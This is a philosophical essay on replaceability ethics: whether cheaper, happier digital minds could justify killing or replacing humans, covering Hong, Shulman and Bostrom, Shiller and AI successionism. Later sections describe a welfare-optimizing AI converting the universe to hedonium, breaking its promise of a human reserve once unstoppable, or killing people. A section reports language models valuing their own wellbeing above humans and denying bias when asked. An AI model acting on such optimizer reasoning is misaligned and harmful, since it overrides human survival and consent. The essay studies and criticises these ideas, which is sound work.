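Language models readily talk about themselves, which makes it hard to judge whether they are self-conscious. A model learns from human writing, so it could produce the sentence "I want to go on existing" whether or not it wants anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tried to check models' reports about themselves against internal activity he controlled. He found the pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a model's processing, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings, and almost never reported an injection when there was none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*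 (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues found a similar ability in openly available models and traced it to the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

These experiments come closest to the test of self-recognition. A model that detects a change in its own processing has some access to its present state, but it may have no desires about the future. Resistance to shutdown would not settle whether it has them, because the model might only be trying to finish a task. The experiments also do not show whether the model feels anything, since a system could monitor its own states without experiencing them. Hardly anyone in the replaceability debate doubts that hens can suffer, and the dispute is about how much they understand of their own lives. Language models already show some capacity for self-monitoring, but it is uncertain whether they are sentient.

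## Whether persons stay protected when replacements are cheap

If a woman wants to go on living and no successor can satisfy that desire for her, creating someone much like her does not make up for her death. But a far happier successor might, and so might many successors who together cost no more to keep alive than she does. Cost has hardly mattered so far because a young hen needs about as much food and space as the hen she replaces.

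### The arithmetic of replacement

Let *w* be the welfare in the rest of the woman's life, and *c* the food, space and other resources it will use. A new being would have welfare *v* over its whole life and use resources *d*. To allow for her desire to live, we multiply her loss by a number *k*. If *k* is 1, the desire adds nothing. If *k* is 10, it takes ten units of new welfare to make up for each unit she loses.

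A *welfare optimizer* is an agent that always does whatever produces the most welfare in total, which here means the total after multiplying her loss by *k*. If it kills her, it can spend *c* on *c*/*d* new beings, whose combined welfare is *vc*/*d*. It will therefore kill her if *vc*/*d* is greater than *kw*, or equivalently if

(*v*/*d*) / (*w*/*c*) > *k*

The left side is the welfare a new being gets from each unit of resources, divided by the welfare the woman gets from the same unit. On Stephen's farm, the next pig lives in the same sty, eats the same feed and enjoys them just as much as the pig it replaces. The ratio is 1, so any *k* above 1 protects a pig that wants to live.

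Much the same is true when one human replaces another. On the total view, a child who would live for 80 good years seemed to more than make up for the death of a woman of 40 with 40 good years left. But the child would also need food and a home for twice as long. If every year costs the same, the ratio is again 1, and even a slight extra weight on the woman's loss is enough to protect her. People who are ill or unhappy have less protection. If a man's medical care makes him five times as expensive to support as a healthy person with the same welfare, *k* must be at least 5 to protect him.

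Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, assumes that the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten AI systems, each with 100 times as much welfare. The ratio of the AI systems' total welfare to the human's is then 1,000, so the desire to live protects the human only if *k* is at least 1,000. In the invented figures that illustrated McMahan's view, *k* was 10 for an adult and 1.1 for a newborn.

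The formula applies only to theories that count new welfare and permit killing to increase the total. On the prior existence view, *v* is zero when the optimizer decides whether to kill, so no ratio is high enough to justify it. A constraint forbids the killing directly, rather than by changing the total.

### Mice instead of people

Small animals, like computers, could raise the ratio above 1. Singer remarks that small happy animals could crowd out people, and a mouse needs very little to live on. Suppose the resources that would keep the woman alive for four more decades, until 80, could instead support 200 mice at a time. If each mouse lived for two years, 4,000 mice could live over that period. If a mouse's year is worth a fiftieth of hers, each mouse has 0.04 units of welfare and together they have 160, compared with her 40.

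| Who replaces whom | New lives for the cost of one | Welfare of each, compared with the one who dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig replaces a pig | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A child replaces the woman of 40 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mice replace the woman (invented figures) | 4,000 | 1/1,000 | 4 |
| AI systems replace a human (Hong's figures) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The result depends entirely on how much a mouse's year is worth, which nobody knows. If it is worth 1/400 of a human year, the ratio falls to 1/2 and the woman is safe even if *k* is 1. Someone who agrees with the utilitarian John Stuart Mill that human pleasures are of a higher quality will choose a low figure. But if richer experience entitles people to resources that would support many mice, then beings with richer experience than ours would have the same claim to the resources that support us.

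### What Singer conceded

In the 2011 online discussion, Leslie Francis objected that other goods could outweigh the debits in Singer's ledger unless those debits had "a kind of absolute moral weight", which Francis found implausible. Singer agreed and conceded that killing a being might be justifiable if its replacement would have "a much better life".

Singer was answering people who raise animals for food, and the ratio on a farm is close to 1. He needed *k* to be above 1 but did not need to say how far above.

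Singer's concession was about a better replacement, not one that is easier to create. But on the total view, one being with 1,000 times the woman's welfare is worth the same as 1,000 beings who each have as much as she does. If creating the first could justify killing her, so could creating the second.

### Finite or absolute priority

McMahan's objection to Singer's mixed theory implies that no value of *k* gives Singer everything he wanted. To protect persons, the theory must give desires priority over preference-independent value, and that priority can be finite or absolute.

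If the weight of a person's desire to live is finite, some number of new lives will outweigh it. This is a distant worry when humans can make room only for other humans, since one death frees the resources for roughly one more life. But if replacements need far fewer resources than a human does, the resources of a single person could support the large number of new lives that McMahan's argument requires.

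If the priority is absolute, *k* is in effect infinite. This is *lexical priority*, a ranking in which no amount of a lower value can outweigh any amount of a higher one. No quantity of pleasure could then justify thwarting the woman's desire to live. But on the debit view, every child will have some frustrated desires, and no amount of love and happiness in the child's life could outweigh them, so it would always be wrong to have children.

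Giving absolute priority only to the desire to live would probably not avoid both results. A child's lesser disappointments would no longer rule out having it, but most people still want to live when they die, and a child born today probably will too. That thwarted desire would count against conceiving the child, and nothing could outweigh it.

One could also put a ceiling on the value of new lives. Suppose the woman's death counts as a loss of 400 units, and each extra happy being adds less than the one before, with their total never exceeding 300. Then no number of newcomers could justify killing her. But the entire human future would also be worth less than her life. If the only way to save her were to make everyone alive today infertile, a defender of the ceiling would have to save her, at least if nobody now alive minded being in the last generation.

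### Priority for existing people's desires

The theory McMahan sketches for Singer gives priority only to the desires of those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose, so a child's future frustrations are no reason not to conceive it. McMahan assumes this priority would be finite, which means enough new lives could still outweigh the woman's.

However, since the theory removes the objection to having children, Singer could make the priority absolute, so that even a ratio of 1,000 would not justify killing the woman. This escapes the dilemma as McMahan states it, but it has other bad consequences, because slight desires would have absolute priority too. People alive today want cheap flights and heating. If climate policy determines who lives in later centuries, the quality of those later lives belongs to the lower kind of value, so the theory implies that we should choose Business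 As Usual however much better Sustainability would be. A couple's wish for a baby would also outweigh any amount of pain the baby would suffer, unless other people objected strongly enough.

Singer could avoid these results by giving absolute priority to existing people's desire to live. This is the best version, but it is still too strong. Under this priority, if switching to clean energy would lead to the death of one construction worker, no benefit to people whose existence depends on the switch could justify making it. A defender might reply that deliberately killing someone is different from accepting a fatal accident on a building site. That is plausible, but it adds a constraint against killing, which a pure utilitarian theory cannot include.

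Any priority for existing desires also gives less protection once the new beings exist. Suppose somebody else creates them with spare resources, and the optimizer must then choose whether to sustain them or the woman. If they want to live as much as she does, their losses also count *k* times over. The two *k*s cancel, so any ratio above 1 counts against her. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make a similar point about theories that favour existing people. Once beings who use resources more efficiently exist, these theories no longer give a special reason to put humans first.

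### Why digital minds might be efficient

Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They describe nine ways a digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer) might become one. Some would make *d* small, and others would make *v* large.

Digital minds might be cheap to create and sustain. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and an adult takes many more years. In one example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. That is 120 times as much life from the same energy, and it would be 120 times as much wellbeing if each digital month were just as good as a human one. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* adds that human bodies have a particular size and need a particular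 amount of food, which limits how much more efficient people could become.

Speed is a less clear advantage. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could live through thousands of years in one calendar year. But they note that running a mind twice as fast would at first take nearly twice the hardware. Speed therefore raises both *v* and *d*. A single mind could use enormous resources, but each year of its experience would take almost as many resources as it would at a slower speed.

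Digital minds might also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Boredom and tolerance also dull lasting pleasures. An engineer designing a mind would not have to copy these limits, and might be able to make pleasures as intense as the worst agony.

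If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, a designer could choose preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. Combined with an absolute priority for desires, the debit view then oddly implies that having a human child is wrong, because some of the child's desires will go unsatisfied. But a machine that wants only the fourteen stars leaves no debt, and if it also feels pleasure, there is a reason to build it. *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin, 2023) uses an antinatalist argument, one against bringing new beings into existence, to oppose creating super-beneficiaries. The debit view would not support that conclusion about minds this easy to satisfy.

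The last of the nine ways concerns the size of a mind, and it also applies to the mice. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get larger, huge numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare. If it grows faster, a few gigantic minds do. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size were the most efficient. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are the most efficient, but it doesn't show how far they fall short.

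The new minds could be replaced too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting obsolete minds and running newer ones on the same hardware. A welfare optimizer would have a similar incentive. If *k* is 10 and each edition gets twice as much welfare from the same hardware as the one before, the fourth edition after any given one gets 16 times as much, enough to justify the switch.

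### What nobody knows about AI welfare

All this assumes that digital minds can have welfare, and no one knows whether any AI system does. Hong calls this an open empirical question and sets it aside to ask whether human survival would be justified even if they did. If AI systems have no welfare, *v* is zero, and replacing a person with any number of them loses the person's welfare and adds none.

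*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented.

Respondents expected minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a human to account for little of all digital welfare early on. The median estimate was 7.5% ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Some pointed out that companies would have little commercial reason to build such minds, or questioned whether saying that one mind has 1,000 times the welfare of another means anything. The doubt about meaning is serious, because the ratio between *v* and *w* can't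 be calculated without a common scale. The doubt about commercial motives is less reassuring, because a high ratio does not require extraordinary individuals. A thousand ordinary minds that together used the same resources as one human would have the same effect. The median respondent also expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

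A capacity for welfare includes a capacity for suffering. In the same survey, 20% of those who answered expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall, for reasons such as mistreatment or painful training. If they are right, the replacement argument fails however easy the minds are to create.

It is also unclear how to count digital minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that they might have strong desires but little conscious experience, and that theories of welfare disagree about whether such desires matter. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), if welfare depends on goals and commitments, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, which become distinct only as the copies diverge. If welfare depends on experience, each copy may count separately. A million identical copies might therefore justify only the same sacrifice as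 one copy, or a million times as much.

### Beneficent Replacement

*Eigenism* (2026) concludes that if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy than humans, utilitarian reasoning favours replacing humanity with them. Hong uses a principle called Beneficent Replacement to ask which theories of value have this implication. The principle holds that any population that includes a happy human would always be better if ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that human's welfare, existed instead of that human and everything else were the same.

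Someone who accepts this can apply it repeatedly, starting with 100 humans who use all the resources in the universe. A population of 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries is better, one of 98 humans and 20 super-beneficiaries is better still, and so on. If "better than" is transitive, the last population, with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans, is the best.

Both the total view and average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, imply the replaceability principle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that an AI maximizing average welfare would aim to keep human numbers low, possibly by killing people.

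More surprisingly, *prioritarianism* also implies it. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare instead of the welfare itself. If the human has one unit of welfare, they add 1 to this sum, while ten super-beneficiaries with 100 units each add 10 × √100, or 100. The square root reduces the super-beneficiaries' total from 1,000 to 100, which is still 100 times the human's. Even if welfare above the human maximum didn't count, ten beings at that maximum would still be better than one.

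Hong finds that strict person-affecting views are the only familiar theories that reject the principle. On these views, one population is better than another only if it is better for someone. Given Hong's assumptions, existing does not make a super-beneficiary better off, so replacement is not an improvement. It is also not worse if the human never exists in the second population. If the two populations were equally good, making one super-beneficiary happier would make the second better than the first without being better for anyone in the first, which these views rule out. Hong concludes that such views must treat the two populations as incomparable.

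Hong's principle compares populations regardless of how one replaces the other. The woman exists whether or not somebody kills her to make room for super-beneficiaries, and being killed makes her worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, killing her can therefore be wrong, even though there is nothing wrong with super-beneficiaries being born instead of humans.

### Group prioritarianism

Hong wants a theory that counts only welfare, judges acts by their outcomes, and still implies that replacing all of humanity would be worse. The proposal, *group prioritarianism*, applies the prioritarian idea to groups, so an extra unit of welfare adds less to the value of the outcome the more welfare a group already has. Hong supports this with a choice between saving 100 polar bears, who would have five units of welfare each per year, and building a mall that would give 1,000 people one unit each.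 The mall would produce more welfare, 1,000 units compared with 500, but many people would think it worse to wipe out the bears.

Suppose humans receive *x*% of all resources and super-beneficiaries receive *y*%, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Humans get *x* units of welfare from their share, and super-beneficiaries, who are 1,000 times as efficient, get 1,000*y*. If the value of each group's welfare is its square root, the best division is the one that maximizes

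√*x* + √(1,000*y*)

At the best division, moving a little more to either side makes no difference, so the two terms must grow at the same rate. That happens when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, which gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom had proposed as a compromise on practical grounds. They thought a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing by giving up 0.01%, while humans might do nearly as well with that share as with all the resources, because digital minds would create such vast wealth.

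With natural logarithms in place of square roots, the sum is ln *x* + ln(1,000*y*). This equals ln *x* + ln *y* + ln 1,000, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The last term is the same for every division, so the efficiency of the super-beneficiaries does not affect which division is best. The best division gives each group half.

Both functions make it worse to replace the last humans, but they differ greatly in how many humans they favour keeping. Suppose 1,000 humans use all the resources between them, and super-beneficiaries already exist. The square-root function would favour keeping one human and replacing the other 999, while the logarithmic function would favour keeping 500. Hong gives no decisive reason to prefer either function.

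The results also depend on what counts as a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and the total view if humans and super-beneficiaries form a single group. Beneficent Replacement follows in both cases. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those whose defining features help to explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But people with exactly as much welfare as Bob might then qualify as a group too. Hong rules them out by appealing to our judgment that nobody deserves extra resources for belonging to such a group. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the case for human survival, because a critic who doubts that humans should survive can reject groups chosen partly for giving acceptable results.

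Digital minds may not form one group either. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were 99 kinds of digital mind and each counted as a separate group, the logarithmic version would give humans 1% of the resources instead of half.

Creating new groups causes another difficulty. If a group's value is the square root of its total welfare, a single group with 1,000 units of welfare has a value of about 32, while two groups with 500 each have a combined value of about 45. A government could therefore improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To avoid this, Hong holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable. The oppression then does not improve the world, but Hong admits that it does not make the world worse either. For the same reason, the theory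 cannot rank a world of only humans against one that humans share with super-beneficiaries.

Even if everyone agreed on the groups, the theory would not protect the woman of 40, because it adds up welfare within each group as the total view does. If somebody kills her and uses her resources to support a happier human, the human group's total welfare rises, so the outcome is better according to the theory.

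## Whether humans could be replaced without being killed

A constraint against killing would stop an optimizer from killing the woman for her resources, but it would not guarantee that she can earn a living or that any humans will live after her. Humanity could disappear without anyone being killed if digital minds outcompeted humans for things both need, or if people chose to have artificial successors instead of children.

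### Claims on money and votes

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people who reject utilitarianism should worry about this too. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources. They could also hurt humans by lowering wages. If it pays to create another digital mind whenever it earns more than it costs to run, wages will fall towards that running cost, which may be too little for a human to live on. The woman of 40 would then need savings or public support.

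The prior existence view protects her only until super-beneficiaries exist. Before then, it gives a reason not to create them, since they would take resources from people who already exist and, on this view, nobody has a duty to create happy beings. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made a related argument in 2010 against creating "posthumans" with greater moral claims than ours. But the prior existence view gives no such reason if the only people who would lose out are born much later and owe their existence to the same choice. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian must conclude, as Shulman and Bostrom write, that we should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful.

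Most other moral theories do not require people to give away everything they own, but ordinary political principles could still leave humans without enough to survive. Suppose a state divides a yearly budget of 1,000 units equally among its residents as a basic income, and each of its 500 human residents needs one unit to survive. Once 500 digital minds have joined them, everyone gets exactly one unit. If any more join, the payment becomes too small to keep a human alive.

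*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, the state can fairly pay them more.

Paying according to need is a good answer to the demand for equal payments, but it only postpones the shortage. Suppose a digital mind needs 1/120 of what a human needs, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. After the state has paid each human one unit, the remaining 500 units will support 60,000 digital minds. If the first 500 keep copying themselves, they will pass that number at the seventh doubling. The state must then leave someone without support. One unit could keep one human alive or 120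 digital minds running, and the principle of paying according to need does not settle who should get it.

Limiting reproduction would help more. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Such rules would apply to anyone with these abilities, so justifying them would not require assuming that humans matter more. But societies would have to adopt them early, because a large majority of digital voters could repeal them.

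Favouring humans as such is harder to justify. States do more for their own citizens than for needier foreigners, which one could defend by saying that we owe more to members of our own communities. But a digital mind that works as someone's assistant or colleague may belong to that person's community more than a human stranger on another continent does. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups.

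### A small share for humans

They propose settling the division in advance, with 0.01% of resources going to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and they suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, the split might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything.

According to the forum post, "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" does not explain the 90% figure. Shulman and Bostrom presumably think extra wealth does little for people who already live very well. But the post notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that advanced technology might offer humans expensive new ways to reach very high levels of well-being. The figure also depends on how much richer the world becomes. If digital minds multiply total resources by a million, 0.01% of the total is 100 times what humanity has today. If they multiply resources by only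 1,000, that share is a tenth of what humanity has today.

To help humans keep their share, Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most digital minds happy beings who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their own successors to want the same. They recognize that many people would object to engineering a human child's loyalties this way. But they point out that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and might be able to do so without causing the guilt or inner conflict a child could suffer. This answers the worry about harm to the minds better than the worry about their consent, since minds designed to approve of the arrangement would approve of it even if it were unfair.

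### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller (2017) argues that humans should willingly give up their place to artificial minds. He assumes that we will be able to give these minds any morally relevant capacity we have, including consciousness, love and creativity, and leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.

Shiller starts from a principle many people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more, even if our choice also changes who will exist. Business As Usual, the policy of burning cheap fuel and leaving later generations worse off, violates this principle. Shiller then argues that we should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would give up comparatively little. Since our choices affect who will live in the far future, we can only choose between populations that are better or worse off. He thinks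 any reason not to choose the worse-off population is also a reason to choose the better-off one.

He adds that almost any major policy will have some bad effects in the distant future. If these counted against a policy but its good effects did not count in its favour, we could hardly adopt any policy.

He adds that human lives are far less good than lives could be, and that they use resources that could support better ones. So once we can create artificial beings that have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, he argues, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He also accepts that people may have a right to choose human children, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent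 thing to do.

This argument is harder to resist than the farmer's because it does not depend on the total view. The same number of individuals exist whether a couple have one artificial child or one human child. Parfit's second woman, who should wait three months to conceive a healthier child, faces the same kind of choice. Someone who thinks she should wait therefore has a reason to take Shiller's argument seriously, even if they deny that extra happy beings make the world better. The question of whether additional lives count arises only with his further claim that the same resources could support more artificial beings than humans.

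Tännsjö has a similar hope. In a 2016 newspaper article, which Knutsson translates in part, Tännsjö writes that it is good for individuals to die and make room for people who see the world with fresh eyes. He then supposes that we could replace humans with beings who are wiser, more peaceful and better at surviving threats to their existence. "Why would 'we' then not step down in favour of them?" he asks. He expects genetically improved beings to come first and artificial intelligences later, and pictures a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot.

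The comparison with generations shows that we can accept our own deaths without wanting the world to end, but not that we should be equally content with any happy successors. Most people leave the world to children they have raised, who speak their language and may finish what they started. A blissful robot might also continue their language and projects, but being blissful does not guarantee that it would. Knutsson answers Tännsjö's vision with a darker one, in which future torture is far worse than anything people have suffered so far. Both visions depend on assumptions about how the successors will live.

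### Replies to Shiller

Shiller considers the objection that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. He replies that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, so building better lives from scratch will probably be easier. He also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, and replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do. He adds that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. But if such communities can remain without much sacrifice, he has given us a reason to greatly reduce our numbers but not to go extinct.

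A better objection is that people alive now could lose too much. Shiller's principle applies only when their loss is comparatively small, and he thinks the last humans could live comfortably in the company of their artificial descendants. But many people want human grandchildren, or want human traditions to continue, and comfort does not satisfy those desires. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. If he is right, the last humans would lose less than they might fear. However, his argument supports creating artificial offspring alongside human children, not in place of them.

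Shiller could answer that almost any sacrifice is comparatively low if it brings about a utopia lasting millions of years. But then the condition would protect no one, because any loss to the present generation would look small beside that gain. He also compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But parents who prefer their own child to a stranger's happier child are not obviously biased in that way, and wanting one's family or culture to continue seems more like that preference than like racism.

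Perhaps the strongest reply is that we could be wrong about whether our artificial successors are conscious. Shiller grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know this, but says the doubt doesn't affect the moral question. It does, however, greatly affect what anyone should do. If humans die out and their successors feel nothing, no one will be left to enjoy the world or correct the mistake, whereas waiting for better evidence would only delay the replacement. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses a more cautious proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), who would create artificial successors as insurance in case a catastrophe destroys humanity. Their plan would keep some of the benefits Shiller wants without requiring humans to make way for their successors.

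### The succession debate in 2025 and 2026

The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested the idea before Shiller, in 1988, as had the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, who calls succession to AI inevitable and says that "we should not resist" it. By 2026, journalists were calling such views *AI successionism*.

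In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and the response of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. In that sentence, Musk does not say what should happen to humans afterwards. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis used the same image in "The Silicon Man", writing that "humans exist as an intermediary step".

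Dan Faggella goes further. According to Shapiro (2026) in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella argues that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar and still finds the arguments compelling, but now disagrees.

These writers seem to value something other than welfare. Shiller's argument requires the successors to have good lives, so it fails if they feel nothing. Someone who thinks humanity's purpose is to launch a greater intelligence could welcome successors that feel nothing, but the replaceability argument does not support that view because it depends on the successors' welfare.

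It is unclear how many people hold such views. Sigal Samuel attended a gathering of successionists and reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026) that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. She denies that the view is fringe. Teslo (2026) quotes Davis in *Handing over humanity*. Teslo has also overheard people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better took our place, but thinks few people there agree. People can attend an event without sharing its aims, so both accounts may be accurate.

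*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that the idea will spread because the dangers of AI are painful to think about and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable is comforting. That might explain why people believe the idea, but it does not refute Shiller's premises.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, opposes replacing humans but objects to the term "AI successionism". Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as they themselves become those posthumans, for example by uploading their minds to computers. This difference matters for replaceability because an upload, like the sleeper's perfect clone, might keep a person's memories and plans, while a separate AI would not.

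A more common position, according to Teslo, is *handoverism*, in which humanity survives but lets an AI direct its future. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and humanity, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values. Teslo objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer controlled, and asks when most of humanity would have consented to this. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handover. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

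Handoverists do not want humans to be replaced. But after a handover, human survival would depend on what the AI valued.

### A universe of pleasure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that works out which moral theory is true and acts on it. If that theory were hedonistic utilitarianism, the AI might convert the accessible universe into *hedonium*, which Bostrom defines in *Science AMA series* as matter organized in the best way to generate pleasurable experience. Everyone would probably die, because running human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. In Suboptimal Earth, new beings at least take our place, but hedonium might contain nobody with a life that we would recognize, only an enormous number of pleasant experiences.

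Bostrom was reluctant to make this sacrifice and suggested that the AI could leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and convert everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies. He admitted that, if the theory is true, anyone who prefers this does not put acting morally above everything else. But he thought the preference was consistent with giving morality great weight, since sparing the Milky Way would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible good.

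The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström disputes this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He points out that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant. The reserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. On the theory Bostrom is assuming, choosing the reserve would then be worse than every wrong people have committed on Earth. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve.

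Häggström is right about hedonistic utilitarianism combined with the total view. A loss does not shrink because there is more happiness somewhere else. People can defend the reserve by saying that those who already exist have a claim to it, but then the justification is that claim rather than the reserve's small size. Ten years after his book, Bostrom (2024) warned against the opposite extreme in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggesting that exclusive concern for the welfare of humans and other earthly beings may be "objectionable and unwise".

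### Why an optimizer would keep its promise

A strict welfare optimizer could still have a practical reason to agree to a reserve. Let *V* be the value of converting everything. Leaving one galaxy in a hundred billion unconverted loses about *V*/10¹¹, so a secure agreement is worth *V*(1 − 1/10¹¹). If the optimizer refuses to compromise, it succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing, so refusing is worth *pV*. It should therefore agree whenever its chance of failure is greater than one in a hundred billion.

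This reasoning changes once the optimizer has won, because nobody can then stop it from taking the last galaxy. Taking it would add *V*/10¹¹, a small fraction of *V* but a vast amount of pleasure. A strict optimizer would break its promise unless keeping the promise produced at least as much welfare.

The optimizer is then in the position of the all-powerful leader Knutsson asked Shulman about in the 2019 forum thread. Knutsson also asked how anyone could guarantee that such a ruler would be able to make a binding commitment, or would have made one before gaining power. Shulman answered that even this ruler might be living in a computer simulation designed to test him, or might one day meet aliens who cared how he had behaved. His choice might also be evidence of what similar rulers do on other planets, including rulers with different values. Knutsson replied that these considerations were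 complicated and speculative. If the chance of living in a simulation were too low, or if new discoveries made distant agents irrelevant, killing everyone could be the best option.

The figure of one in a hundred billion seems to help Shulman, since a ruler could hardly be that certain nobody was testing him. But equally remote possibilities count against the reserve. Humans living in it might build a rival AI, for example. Knutsson notes that an AI with utilitarian values might kill humans to stop them from interfering with its plans, or use so many resources that they starve. Humans would then survive only if one set of tiny probabilities happened to outweigh another. They would be much safer with an AI that was not a strict optimizer and cared about keeping its promises for other reasons.

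### How language models trade lives

Researchers have begun to test what current AI systems value, including how they weigh one life against another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose which they would prefer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders because answers varied. They fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread. The further apart two outcomes' average utilities are, the more reliably the language model chooses the one with the higher average.

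The larger the model, the better its choices fitted such a scale. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people from each country and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* depend on the country. Two numbers of lives are worth the same when their utilities are equal. On this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country if someone asks it directly.

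These preferences are alarming, but a welfare optimizer would not have them. It would value equally good lives equally wherever people lived, and would value 10,000 such lives 10,000 times as much as one. On the fitted curve, going from 1,000 lives to 10,000 adds no more value than going from one to ten. If the curve also applied to choices under uncertainty, the model would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either one person or 10,000. The coin toss saves about 5,000 people on average, so an optimizer would much prefer it.

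The exchange rates also depend heavily on context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five other models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with the models' answers when asked directly. The models' broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the median change in the exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. So a single figure such as GPT-4o's describes how a model answers a certain kind of question, and may not describe a settled value.

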